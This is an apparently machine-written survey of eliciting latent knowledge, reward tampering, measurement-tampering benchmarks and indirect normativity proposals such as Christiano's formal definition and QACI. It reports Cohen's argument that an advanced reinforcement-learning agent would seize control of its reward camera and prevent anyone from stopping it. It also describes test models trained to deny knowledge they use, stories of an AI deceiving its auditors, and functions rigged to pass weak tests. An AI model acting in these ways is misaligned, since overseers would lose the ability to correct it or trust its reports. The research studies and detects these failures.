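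In 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved that if the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern an agent can learn, every agent that remains optimal under all changes to its environment imitates the evaluator instead of answering honestly. This result is stricter than the bit count, because an agent that ignores the pattern earns less reward and so isn't optimal, however short the description of "strawberry" is. The proof assumes that developers and agent share one list of variables and that each question clearly names one of them, so it doesn't cover ontology mismatch. Their impossibility result for perfect feedback applies to training that doesn't favour any one of several equally capable agents, so avoiding it would require some reason to prefer the honest agent.

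### Penalties that might favour the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues look for such a reason in regularisers, penalties on some feature of the reporter other than its answers. They play a game in which a "builder" proposes a penalty and a "breaker" looks for any possible case in which training still produces the human simulator.

A penalty on complexity favours the translator only if the translator's dictionary is simpler than the simulator's whole model of a human. The model of a human has a fixed size, but the dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as fields, the translator must map fields to atoms, atoms to molecules and molecules to diamonds, and may end up longer than the model of the human.

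*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post that builds on Christiano's work, gives another reason to doubt this penalty. If the predictor already contains a model of the human, a reporter that mimics people can treat the question as a string of characters and look up what the human would reply. An honest reporter has to interpret the question by matching English to the predictor's internal statements. It could perhaps borrow that matching from the model of the human, since humans understand English. This would be difficult if the predictor models people neuron by neuron. If the model includes human biases, the reporter might also copy those.

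The post then tries to offset the complexity of specifying the honest reporter. It leaves a gap in the world model where the human belongs, and requires that whatever fills the gap would answer as the honest reporter does. The reporter's knowledge of English should then determine most of the human's, so specifying both should take little more than specifying one. One variant drops the requirement for questions the human couldn't understand, but a human who understands nothing then trivially meets the requirement. The post calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and considers it basically fatal to the approach.

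Another option is to penalize computing time. The simulator has to reason through its whole model of the human to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But with $10^{13}$ variables in the predictor, even looking things up could be slow, and the reasoning the human needs in training may be easy. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this penalty, because they can't rule out that some set of training questions is hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

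A more elaborate version also counts against the reporter all the computing that the predictor does before the reporter can answer. This seems to favour the translator, which can answer once the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, while the simulator needs the predictor to work out what the camera will show. The advantage disappears if the thief begins by rigging the camera so well that nobody will ever notice anything. What people will believe is then settled before the theft, so a bad reporter can say that the diamond is safe before the translator can answer.

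The translator also depends on details of its own predictor. It might check whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would produce gibberish with any other predictor. The simulator needs only the video, so it works with many predictors, and engineers could penalise it for working with so many. A bad reporter could escape the penalty by memorising its own predictor and outputting nonsense with any other. It would have little to memorise if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of basic physics might.

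People could also compare the reporter's answers across cases. If two situations are almost identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a simulator reports tampering only in that one, and the inconsistency looks suspicious. A more capable simulator would predict which checks people can make and give answers that pass them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists and sometimes takes little computation, but they describe their argument as "very far from watertight".

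The breaker wins by describing a possible case, however unlikely, so none of this shows that ordinary training produces human simulators. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50 per cent that the worst case has a solution. In 2026 Friedl and colleagues still treated the problem as open and offered no solution.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, look for uses of a predictor that need no reporter. They compare a language model to the vault's predictor, and the whole procedure that collected the model's training text to the camera. A user can ask what would follow if the camera showed a diamond, but can't ask what would follow if the diamond were really there. Even a web address attached to an article is only an observation, and someone could have faked it. Such a predictor could still be valuable, for instance to forecast what a research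 project will have produced in a year. But Hubinger and colleagues agree that using it directly to choose actions would probably require some access to what it represents about the world.

### When the label is a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions lead to more reward, so the reward serves as the label. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would interfere with the source of its reward. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument using a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

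Two models explain every reward so far. In the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the box. In the *proximal* model, it is the number the camera captures. The agent can tell them apart by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the reward rises to 1, the distal model is wrong. The reward will rise, because the wiring delivers whatever number the camera captures.

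Whether the agent would try this depends on several assumptions. It must form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would, and it must value information sensibly when it plans. It must not start out believing that the distal model is overwhelmingly more likely, and the experiment must sacrifice little reward. Suppose the agent expects 10,000 more rewards and gives the proximal model a probability of 1 per cent. If that model is right, the paper would add 0.4 to each reward, or 4,000 in all, so a 1 per cent chance of that gain makes the experiment worth about 40. At a probability of one in a billion, the experiment is worth practically nothing.

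Cohen thinks a chess program is in the second situation, because "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a model that includes a planet, a computer and people who could change the score. But an agent that works in the wider world already needs to model cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

The designers might hold up the paper themselves during training and press a button that means "this reward doesn't count". The agent could then learn that reward is what the camera sees when nobody presses the button, which is only slightly more complicated than a rule without the button. Cohen leaves open whether enough interventions like this could make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider plausible.

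If an agent believes the proximal model, its best strategy is to control what the camera sees for as long as possible and prevent anyone from stopping it. The argument's remaining assumptions concern whether the agent could succeed. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen assigns probabilities to the assumptions and concludes that the chance of an existential catastrophe is above 35 per cent.

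Critics question whether a trained agent would pursue reward at all. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, but the resulting agent may care about something else. A monk may suspect that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because taking it would change what he cares about. The usual reply is that an agent fits the assumptions, whatever its deeper motive, if it learns from its rewards what counts as success and then pursues success. That seems right for an agent that has to keep discovering what its task is, but is much less clear for one whose goals became fixed during training and which no longer uses reward as evidence. Other critics accept that agents may interfere with their rewards but doubt that catastrophe follows.

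Cohen doesn't think the conclusion is inevitable either, and has designed an agent that breaks the assumption about planning. The paper discusses several remedies, including agents that maximize only the next reward, agents that imitate people and agents that avoid risk, and raises concerns about each.

### Experiments on fakes and hidden knowledge

Yudkowsky's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* proposed a small-scale test of the whole problem. Researchers would have to demonstrate an algorithm that could spoof its own senses but learns to pursue only the real object. Most experiments have tried the easier task of finding out from a model whether an apparent success is real or whether its answer is true.

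*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) was an early attempt to avoid labels altogether. It introduced contrast-consistent search, which searches a model's activations for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. The paper tested this method by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The search still found the right answers in UnifiedQA's activations 83.8 per cent of the time, compared with 82.1 per cent without the misleading questions. This suggests that a model can represent an answer it doesn't give. However, people's opinions about a statement and its negation are also usually opposite, so consistency alone can't distinguish what is true from what people would say.

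In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used 12 datasets to train models that make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" is in the prompt. They fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to fit it. The result on harder questions matters more for eliciting latent knowledge, where people can label only the easy cases. A separate method that looked for unusual internal activity flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

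Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the vault into short Python programs. Each begins with a diamond in a list, and a protector and a robber then alter the list. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks so that they pass, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

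The training set had 5,000 trusted programs without successful tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. Among the untrusted programs, 40 per cent passed every check with the diamond present, and 10 per cent passed every check without it. The detection methods had to separate these two groups without ground-truth labels for any untrusted program. One method used failed tampering. If the measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with them, so the team trained a probe to recognise such cases and then applied it to programs where all the measurements agreed.

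Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. A second dataset consists of stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI that must reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors instead. On these stories, the probe for disagreement did best but was far from perfect. A probe fitted only to trusted stories scored below 0.5, ranking fakes above real successes. On a third dataset, about properties of texts, the probe for disagreement again beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling.

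On a fourth dataset, about whether a function is correct, no method improved much on the baselines. One faulty function is supposed to add two numbers but returns twice the first, and it passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Roger and colleagues built these datasets without training any AI to tamper, so we can't tell from the results how the methods would do against a system that searched for tampering the methods can't detect.

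In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested ways to extract knowledge that a model denies having. They trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One family, for example, gave replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Another language model, the auditor, tried to guess the secret using various techniques, some of which examined the trained model's internals. The best techniques in every setting were based on prefilling, in which the researcher writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets it continue.

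It is encouraging that such a simple method worked best. But the researchers had planted the secrets, which were facts that people can easily state and check. The harder ELK cases involve facts that no labeller can check, and perhaps some that people have no words for.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes to use differences between labellers. The model is trained on evaluations of varying quality and told how good each one is. It is then asked for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve, although no such evaluator took part in training. If an ideal evaluator knows all the relevant facts, this answer is the honest one. But the training examples don't determine how the model will extrapolate to an ideal evaluator. If labellers with better eyesight reject more plastic strawberries, the model might extrapolate to a labeller who rejects all of them, or to one who still accepts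 the most realistic ones.

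## Defining a person as the simplest model of their recorded behaviour

If training examples don't determine how a model extrapolates to an ideal evaluator, designers could try to write a definition that does. Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world as how good "I" would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. To use this definition, a programmer has to specify who "I" is.

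Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to do this with mathematics alone. Applied to the judge, the proposal starts by putting her in a closed room with a terminal and recording everything she reads and types there. The closed room is meant to ensure that all the outputs come from her. The terminal reduces her dealings with the world to two lists of symbols, the inputs $i_1,i_2,\dots$ and the outputs $o_1,o_2,\dots$

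The designers then define the judge as the simplest model consistent with the record:

$$M^*=\arg\min_M\big\{|M| : M(i_1,\dots,i_t)=o_t\ \text{for every recorded } t\big\},$$

where $|M|$ is the length of the program $M$ in bits. This gives them a mathematical object to stand for her, although nobody has scanned her brain or understands how it works. Bostrom called the recording method the "crypt".

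Finally, the designers describe a favourable hypothetical setting, in which $M^*$ has a powerful computer and as much time as it needs. The AI's goal is whatever $M^*$ eventually decides on. The designers then only have to specify who should work out what is good, and under what conditions, rather than work it out themselves.

The AI doesn't have to run $M^*$. It can reason about what $M^*$ would conclude, much as we can be confident, without simulating the judge, that she would object to being poisoned. Christiano hoped that an AI as intelligent as we are would understand the definition as we do, and perhaps realise that it could learn about $M^*$ by watching people or asking them.

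Early readers worried that the AI might try to make the hypothetical judge choose an easy goal. One reply was that her deliberations should at first take no input from the AI, so that its choices can't affect them. Another worry was that reasoning about $M^*$ might in practice require so much computation that the AI would consume the world's resources to do it. Christiano thought the proposal was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

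### Why simplicity might lead to the judge

The reason to expect that $M^*$ would resemble the judge comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents it as a mixture of all computable ways of assigning probabilities to a sequence. If $\mu_j(x)$ is the probability that the $j$th of these gives to a record $x$, and $w(j)$ is its initial weight, the mixture gives the record the probability

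$$\xi(x)=\sum_j w(j)\,\mu_j(x).$$

Every term in the sum is positive or zero, so $\xi(x)$ is at least $w(j)\mu_j(x)$ for any $j$ we choose. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2\xi(x)\ \le\ -\log_2\mu_j(x)-\log_2 w(j).$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss in bits. A prediction that gave the actual outcome a probability of one eighth adds 3 bits. The universal prior is the simplicity prior applied to all programs, so for a program of $k$ bits the last term is about $k$. If some million-bit program predicts the judge as well as anything can, the mixture's total loss exceeds that program's by at most about a million bits, however long the record grows, so the mixture's predictions must become nearly as good. Christiano's definition uses the shortest program instead of the mixture, but each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs have most of the weight in the mixture anyway.

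No computer can carry out this procedure exactly. Sterkenburg traces the reason to an argument that Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can compute a sequence on which it keeps failing, by always choosing a next bit that it gives a probability of at most one half. A predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence therefore cannot be computable. This matters less for a definition than for a forecasting method, because a definition can be precise even if nobody can calculate what it refers to.

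A critic objected that minds are fragile, so a slightly wrong model of a person might not be a person at all. Christiano answered that fragility makes a mind easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model soon makes bad predictions. Suppose the right model predicts each of the judge's yes-or-no answers with 80 per cent confidence and is right 80 per cent of the time, while a damaged model gives yes and no a 50 per cent chance each. Each answer then favours the right model by about 0.28 bits on average. A thousand answers favour it by about 280 bits, enough to outweigh the advantage of a damaged model that is 250 bits shorter.

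This is a good answer to the worry about damaged brains. But the record can never refute a rival that reproduces all of it, and that rival may not be a model of a brain.

### Three programs that fit the same record

Four months before the proposal, Christiano (2011) pointed out in *Hazards for formal specifications* that if a deterministic universe has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour will essentially be that description. We would then have learned nothing about the person alone. A program that simulates a universe also needs an address specifying where in the simulation to read the output. The illustrative numbers below show what contributes to a program's length.

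| Program | What it has to specify | Length in bits (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| A direct model of the judge's brain | Her connections and memories | 1,000,000,000 |
| Physics plus the judge's address | Laws and initial state (2,000), place and time (800), how to read words from her nerves (20,000) | 22,800 |
| Physics plus the cable's address | Laws and initial state (2,000), place and time (800), how to read symbols from voltages (500) | 3,300 |

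Eight hundred bits can single out one of about $10^{240}$ places and moments. The programs that use physics are short because they describe how the universe began and simulate it until it contains the judge, rather than describing her directly. This takes an enormous amount of computation, but the universal prior counts only a program's length.

Reading the record from the cable that carries the judge's typing is simpler than reading it from the judge herself, because a voltage is either high or low, whereas a program that starts from her nerves needs a rule for turning muscle commands into letters. On these numbers, the cable program has $2^{19{,}500}$ times the weight of the program with the judge's address. More data from the terminal won't reduce this ratio, since both programs predict the data perfectly.

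The shortest description also depends on the length of the record. A file of 1,000 yes-or-no answers takes at most 1,000 bits to copy, so a copy is shorter than any program in the table. If the judge's typing carries about 5 bits per second, the cable program becomes shorter than a copy after eleven minutes. A year of eight-hour days would yield only about 50 million bits, so a billion-bit model of her brain would still be longer than a copy of everything she had typed.

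The comparison changes if physics is not deterministic. A universe program would then also have to specify how the chance events that led to this judge turned out, which could take more bits than a model of her brain. The direct model might therefore be shorter than the universe programs, but the program with the judge's address would gain no advantage over the one with the cable's, because both would have to include the same chance events.

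These programs all fit the past, but Christiano's definition requires answers to questions that nobody asked the judge. A simulation of history contains the questions she received, so it can reproduce her answers while ignoring whatever input we give it. If we give the cable program a new question from the hypothetical setting, it may return what she typed next on the actual day, or what a repairman's tester sent down the cable the following week. To get her answer to the new question, we would have to mark the right location in the simulated physics and replace what is there.

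### The choice of machine

The choice of programming language matters here too, because a program's length depends on which universal machine (a computer that can imitate any other) runs it. In forecasting, new data eventually outweigh the difference between two machines, but in Christiano's definition the record ends before the hypothetical questions begin, so no later data can correct an unlucky choice of machine.

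Suppose two programs reproduce a judge's recorded behaviour but give opposite answers to a question about child custody. The program that answers yes is ten bits shorter than the other on one machine and ten bits longer on another. The simplest model of the judge then depends on the choice of machine, even though she is the same person in both cases.

A person in an empty room who follows written instructions and has an endless notebook would also be a universal machine. On this machine, "the woman at the end of the street is a witch" is a very short program. A direct model of the judge might also be much shorter, since the machine already contains a human mind, but anyone who can write down such a machine has already specified that mind.

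Choosing the simplest universal machine requires a machine to measure simplicity, and we can construct one that gives the shortest code to itself. Pruss (2026) regards the choice of language as the big philosophical problem for priors of this kind. A language that "cuts nature exactly at the joints" would solve it, but we don't know that language, and without it the choice is arbitrary. Lewis relied on the same joints to answer Putnam, so any doubts we have about natural properties also apply to the definition. A conventional programming language seems a sensible choice and probably avoids the wilder results, but nobody has shown that it makes the judge simpler than the cable.

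### Simulators with aims of their own

Christiano also listed hazards that arise if the recording takes place in a simulation run by someone else. A simulator with far greater resources could predict what the judge will type by simulating the experiment in advance. If it could alter her surroundings, it could control the results without her noticing. The judge herself might also shape the definition if she realised what the record was for. Christiano raised this last possibility for agents that follow timeless decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were deciding what every copy or simulation of itself does.

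In 2016 he developed the worry about simulators into an argument that the universal prior is "malign". LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts about it from 2018 to 2025. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives a detailed version, which begins with an invented programming language where every letter must appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to call an interpreter for ordinary Python and write the rest in Python. Likewise, the shortest program that predicts what a person types might run a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

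The argument is that the universal prior includes every program, and some short ones simulate universes with simple laws. In some of these universes, life evolves, spreads, and gains control of much of what happens there. Its members can work out that a program that simulates their universe and reads data from it in a simple way, such as checking one spot at regular intervals, is fairly short. If they want to influence other universes, they can look for people about to base an important decision on the universal prior. They then make the spot display the record those people have, followed by a continuation that serves their own aims.

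None of this planning adds to the program's length, because the program specifies only the universe and the spot. Xu estimates that the rules of Conway's Game of Life (a simple grid world), a starting pattern and a way to read the output might take about 16 bytes, and suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with such inhabitants. But the information that someone is using this prior, on this machine, for an important decision might take a megabyte. Any program that predicts the decision-maker's data has to supply that information, and the simulators supply it by searching for such decisions.

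The simulators can ignore most of what the honest program has to rule out. Xu guesses that they need to care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, those whose prior favours them, and only one decision in a thousand. Together these factors give them an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, makes a related point about addresses. An honest program has to specify that the data come from a sensor on an inhabited planet and not from the inside of a star, while simulators who target decision-makers have already specified most of this by doing so.

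Wyeth quotes Wei Dai's version, in which the simulators live under the same laws of physics as their targets. The two programs then have lengths

$$K(P)+K(I_{\text{real}}\mid P)+K(\text{address}_{\text{real}})\quad\text{and}\quad K(P)+K(I_{\text{sim}}\mid P)+K(\text{address}_{\text{sim}}),$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest description, $P$ stands for the laws and $I$ for the starting conditions. (Each address is described given everything before it.) If both universes have equally simple starting conditions and equally short addresses, a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of the original, an advantage of about 40 bits.

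If the argument works, it is especially damaging to Christiano's definition. Xu discusses using the universal prior, as a last resort, to construct a utility function that controls the entire future. This decision would be among the most important possible, so it would attract more interest from simulators than almost any other, and the resulting utility function would probably represent the values of some simulated universe.

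### Is the universal prior really malign?

In a review of Xu's post, John Wentworth objected that Solomonoff's guarantee limits what simulators can do. They lose weight with each wrong prediction, so with enough data they can't keep any influence unless they predict honestly. One reply was that they could predict honestly almost all the time and deviate only on important decisions where no feedback will arrive.

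How much this matters depends on how people use the predictor. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a set-up in which people use one to forecast what a human in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. The human then does the thinking, and the predictor receives the real text. Christiano's hypothetical judge never does the thinking, so the predictor never receives a real text to compare with its forecast. Simulators could therefore deviate safely on every question that matters to the definition.

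nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, objects that beings inside a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses an uncomputable prior. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but such people would favour fast programs, and simulated universes are slow. One reply compares the simulators to an expert who is one of ten advising a government. The expert can guess which signals the government trusts and exploit them without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist was not convinced, because treating the simulators as if they had exact access to the prior may assume away the very limits that would stop them.

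This objection is weaker against Christiano's definition than against prediction in general. The people who write the definition don't calculate the universal prior, and the AI only reasons about it. Computable beings can write such a definition and reason about the prior, so simulators could in principle simulate the whole episode.

Wyeth, who had been sceptical of the argument, came to think that it isn't obviously flawed, but still lists many conditions it has to meet. The simulators' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early, since very late times may need long addresses. Its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes, have vast computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rival simulators. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". Another reviewer of Xu's post complained, fairly, that nobody had compared the number of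 such universes among short programs with the number of decisions their inhabitants might want to influence. On the illustrative numbers above, simulators who take 3,200 bits in total to specify would dominate the cable program, and simulators who take 3,400 bits would hardly matter.

Designers could also penalise slow programs. The speed prior that Xu describes adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If simulating the universe up to the judge's first keystroke takes $10^{120}$ steps, the penalty is only about 400 bits. This might be enough to rule out some simulators, but the cable program would still be far shorter than a billion-bit brain. A strict time limit would exclude the universe programs altogether, though it must still allow a model of the judge to run. It would probably help more with the problem of addresses than any other measure discussed here. Xu also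 reports Evan Hubinger's argument that even a fast program may contain a slower one with aims of its own, since finding a fast program can take longer than running a slow one.

Other critics think the problem extends beyond the Solomonoff prior. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that it follows from a more general argument about simulations. Vanessa Kosoy, in her review of Xu's post, holds that it affects any capable reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are about its own observations. Such a reasoner has to explain why it sees the world from one particular place, and "someone is simulating this viewpoint" can be a short explanation.

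Kosoy's remedy is to have hypotheses describe the physical world without singling out the reasoner's viewpoint, which removes the advantage the simulators get from having a shorter address. A commenter in the same discussion agreed that this would help, but warned that the vulnerability seems to return if we define an AI's utility by applying Solomonoff's method to someone's experiences, "e.g. by learning a human". The definition of the AI's goal then still contains the address, even though we removed it from the AI's beliefs.

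### Asking for less from the model

Christiano later came to think that designers should use imperfect descriptions, whether a definition of a human mind or language, only to convey an indirect instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want", with advice like "when the time comes, ask people". He considered such instructions much less fragile targets than values specified directly through those descriptions.

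Suppose a model of the judge is slightly wrong about how she weighs liberty against safety. If we ask it for a complete theory of value, the error could affect every part of the answer. If we ask it what the AI should do next, it will probably output "ask the real judge", as models of many other sensible people would. Getting this answer doesn't require a perfect copy of her, so errors in a roughly human model are less serious. But we have no reason to expect this answer if the shortest program reads a cable or serves a simulator.

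In a later version of the idea, Christiano imagined people who deliberate for as long as they like and can review all of the AI's inputs and outputs. They then rate its behaviour from $-1$ to 1, where 0 means nothing morally relevant happened. The AI still has to identify these people and separate their considered judgements from their mistakes.

### The finished definition and the judge

We can now put the three earlier questions about custody, the clerk and the judge's retirement to $M^*$.

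Under the definition, the custody question has a definite answer once the designers have fixed a record, a universal machine and a rule for breaking ties. The answer is whatever $M^*$ outputs, even if nobody can calculate it. An AI could treat a conversation with the judge as evidence about that output, but the conversation is good evidence only if $M^*$ works like her. If $M^*$ reads the cable, her opinion about custody may be unrelated to that output.

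If a clerk typed forty of the answers, $M^*$ has to reproduce those forty too. The simplest model might describe a judge and a clerk who takes over at lunch, or a single rather inconsistent person. As with the fitting objective, learning about the clerk later doesn't change $M^*$, so the definition relies on the closed room to keep other people out.

If the record is closed, $M^*$ stays the same when the judge retires and a program replaces her. The AI can't change its goal by drugging her or typing at her terminal, which is an advantage over a pointer to whoever is answering now. But because $M^*$ is a program, a faithful simulation of the judge satisfies it as well as she does, and so does her counterpart on Twin Earth. The definition gives the AI no reason to protect her, even if the designers wanted that, except to the extent that $M^*$'s outputs call for it. Of the three programs in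 the table, the direct model of her brain contains no reference to where she is. The other two each pick out something at a particular place and time, but the shorter one picks out a cable rather than the judge.

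## Locating a process inside a model of the physical world

Christiano's definition doesn't mention a person, so the shortest program that reproduces the judge's typing may read a cable. Designers could instead give the learner hypotheses about the whole physical world and write a separate rule that finds the judge in each one. The rule would take a world model $w$ and return $J_w$, which in the pointing objective stood for whatever produced the file according to $w$.

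Suppose $w$ describes the courthouse atom by atom. To find a file in it, the rule needs a location, such as a particular memory chip on a particular Monday morning. It also needs an encoding, which specifies which voltages count as a 1 and the sequence in which to read them, and a causal order, which distinguishes questions from answers. Because the designers care about questions that nobody asked, the rule also needs a way to change the question inside $w$ and work out what would have happened.

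A *bridge rule* translates between physics and data. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel explain why learners that rely on bridge rules behave oddly. A rule for reading data off a clump of dust in space takes about as many bits to specify as a rule for reading it off a computer, so such a learner gives about the same initial probability to being the dust as to being the computer. It also gives too much probability to strange exceptions. "When every pixel goes black, new laws apply" is a short addition to a theory of camera data, but it would be very contrived as a law of physics, since a camera is a complicated object with no special role in nature. The learner may therefore be uncertain how throwing a towel over the camera would affect the rest of the world.

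### Two files as landmarks

Leake and Persson, who worked at the research group Orthogonal, proposed the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) as a way to refer to a person without describing one. Before the AI starts work, a computer generates a long random file, the question, and sends it to the user. The user spends a day on it and sends back a file with an answer. The designers can then refer to the user as whoever received the first file and produced the second. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question file had contained something else, such as "return a good scoring of actions".

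One day is short, but the answer from one hypothetical day can be the question for the next. The user can pass on notes and software this way until, on one of the days, they give a final answer.

The AI has to find the question file in each hypothesis about physics. A candidate location consists of two programs. The decoder $f$ splits a state of the world, $\omega$, into the file $b$ and everything else, $\tau$. The encoder $g$ combines $\tau$ with another file of the same length, $b'$, and returns a world that contains $b'$ instead. In simplified notation, the weight of a location is

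$$\text{weight}(f,g)=2^{-K(f,g)}\;\delta(\omega)\;\operatorname*{average}_{b'}\;\frac{S\big(\omega,\,g(b',\tau)\big)}{T(f,g)}.$$

Here $K(f,g)$ is the length of the shortest description of the two programs, and $T(f,g)$ is their running time. The factor $\delta(\omega)$ is larger the sooner $\omega$ comes after the point where the search begins, and $S$ measures how much of their past the real and altered worlds share. The description of $\tau$ adds nothing to $K(f,g)$, however long it is, because $f$ computes it from the world.

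To ask a new question $q'$, the AI puts $q'$ in place of the real question, runs the physics forward and looks for an answer $r$. Write $A(r\mid q')$ for the total weight of the places where it finds $r$, rescaled so that the weights of all the answers add up to 1. The score of an action $a$ is then

$$\mathrm{Score}(a)=\sum_{\alpha}P(\alpha)\sum_{\ell}\text{weight}(\ell)\sum_{r}A_{\alpha,\ell}(r\mid q'_0)\;u_r(a),$$

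where $\alpha$ is a hypothesis about physics, $\ell$ is a location of the question in it, $q'_0$ is the first hypothetical question, and $u_r$ is the scoring function that the answer $r$ spells out in formal mathematics. The AI looks for one action with a high score.

We can follow the steps in a world of four cells that contain 1, 0, 0, 1 at noon. The first two cells hold the question, 10. At one o'clock, the world's law copies them in reverse order into the last two cells, which gives the answer, 01. This law plays the part of the user. To find what the answer to 11 would have been, we put 11 in the first two cells, apply the law and read 11 in the last two.

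But another decoder could read the *last* two cells at noon, swap the 0s and 1s, and also find 10. If we insert the new question there, the law overwrites it at one o'clock, and the answer is 01 whatever we ask. If the swap adds three bits to the description and the other factors are equal, this location has an eighth of the weight of the right one. The AI would then give the answer 11 a weight of 8/9 and 01 a weight of 1/9.

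Long random files make such accidents much less of a threat. Any $n$ cells "contain" the question if the decoder flips the right ones, but listing which ones to flip takes about $n$ bits. This divides the weight by only about 4 for a two-bit question, but by about $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ for a billion-bit question.

The AI can't search for the text of a hypothetical answer, because it doesn't yet know that text. Leake and Persson therefore give each answer a signature, a string of $2^{31}$ bits calculated from the answer and the question. They want this calculation to require a very large amount of computation, because otherwise a decoder could take any text in the world, compute the matching signature itself and output the text as an answer.

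### Accidental matches and planted copies

A computer usually holds several copies of a file. If the decoder finds a backup of the question on another disk, changing that backup has no effect on what the user reads. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier version of the proposal, lists this general kind of failure among several others: locations that work in the real world may return garbage in altered ones, possibly enough to drown out the signal.

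Signatures should help with the backup. A user who never saw $q'$ would sign with the original question, so the search for an answer signed for $q'$ would find nothing of the right kind. But Leake and Persson rescale the answers from each question location so that an answer doesn't count for less because it is hard to find, and this seems to undo some of the protection. Some very contrived decoder will always find something, and if a location yields nothing else, rescaling gives that result full weight.

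Agents can also create false locations on purpose. Suppose the true location takes 300 bits to describe, and a distant civilisation, or the AI itself, builds a copy of the question beside some cosmic landmark, with a machine that returns convenient answers. If the copy's location takes only 270 bits to describe, then, ignoring the other factors, the copy has $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times the weight of the original.

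The earlier version addresses this by favouring locations causally upstream of the AI. In its strict form, the filter finds the first running instance of the AI and accepts only a question followed by an answer, both before that instance. An AI therefore gains nothing by filling most of its future with copies, because they all come too late. Agents who lived before the question existed could plant a copy only by guessing a long random file. The filter gives much less protection against someone who simulates the whole history, because the simulation also contains the question, the answer and the AI in the right order.

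Leake and Persson's later version uses two large bodies of data about the AI's surroundings instead of locating the AI itself. One was recorded before the question and the other between the question and the launch, and the version accepts a question only if it falls between them. For each decoder, it also takes the match nearest in time, but a different, simpler decoder could still match only a distant copy. The weight falls roughly with the square of the number of time steps, so a copy a thousand times further away loses a factor of about a million, or 20 bits. The copy beside the landmark had an advantage of 30 bits, so it would still have the greater weight if it passed the other checks.

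The formulas can't be computed exactly, so the AI is supposed to approximate them. *a rough sketch* offers as a reason for hope that even a human can make some helpful guesses about which actions the formulas would select. But we make those guesses by imagining what a sensible user would answer, so we are already assuming that the formulas find the user. The later version still doesn't choose a signature function, though it gives requirements for one, and it doesn't settle whether to average the scoring functions or have them bargain with each other.

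### When does a physical system run a program?

The strict filter needs to recognise the first running instance of the AI. This is harder than recognising a file, which is a pattern at one moment, because a program runs over time. Philosophers have also argued that nearly anything can be said to run nearly any program.

In 1988 Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical system runs every finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. Suppose an automaton without inputs alternates between *yes* and *no*, and we watch a rock for four minutes. Light and heat keep disturbing the rock, so it never returns to exactly the same state. If we call its successive states $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$, and define "yes" as "$s_1$ or $s_3$" and "no" as "$s_2$ or $s_4$", the rock alternates between yes and no as the automaton does. Searle made the same point about the wall behind him.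 He said it was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

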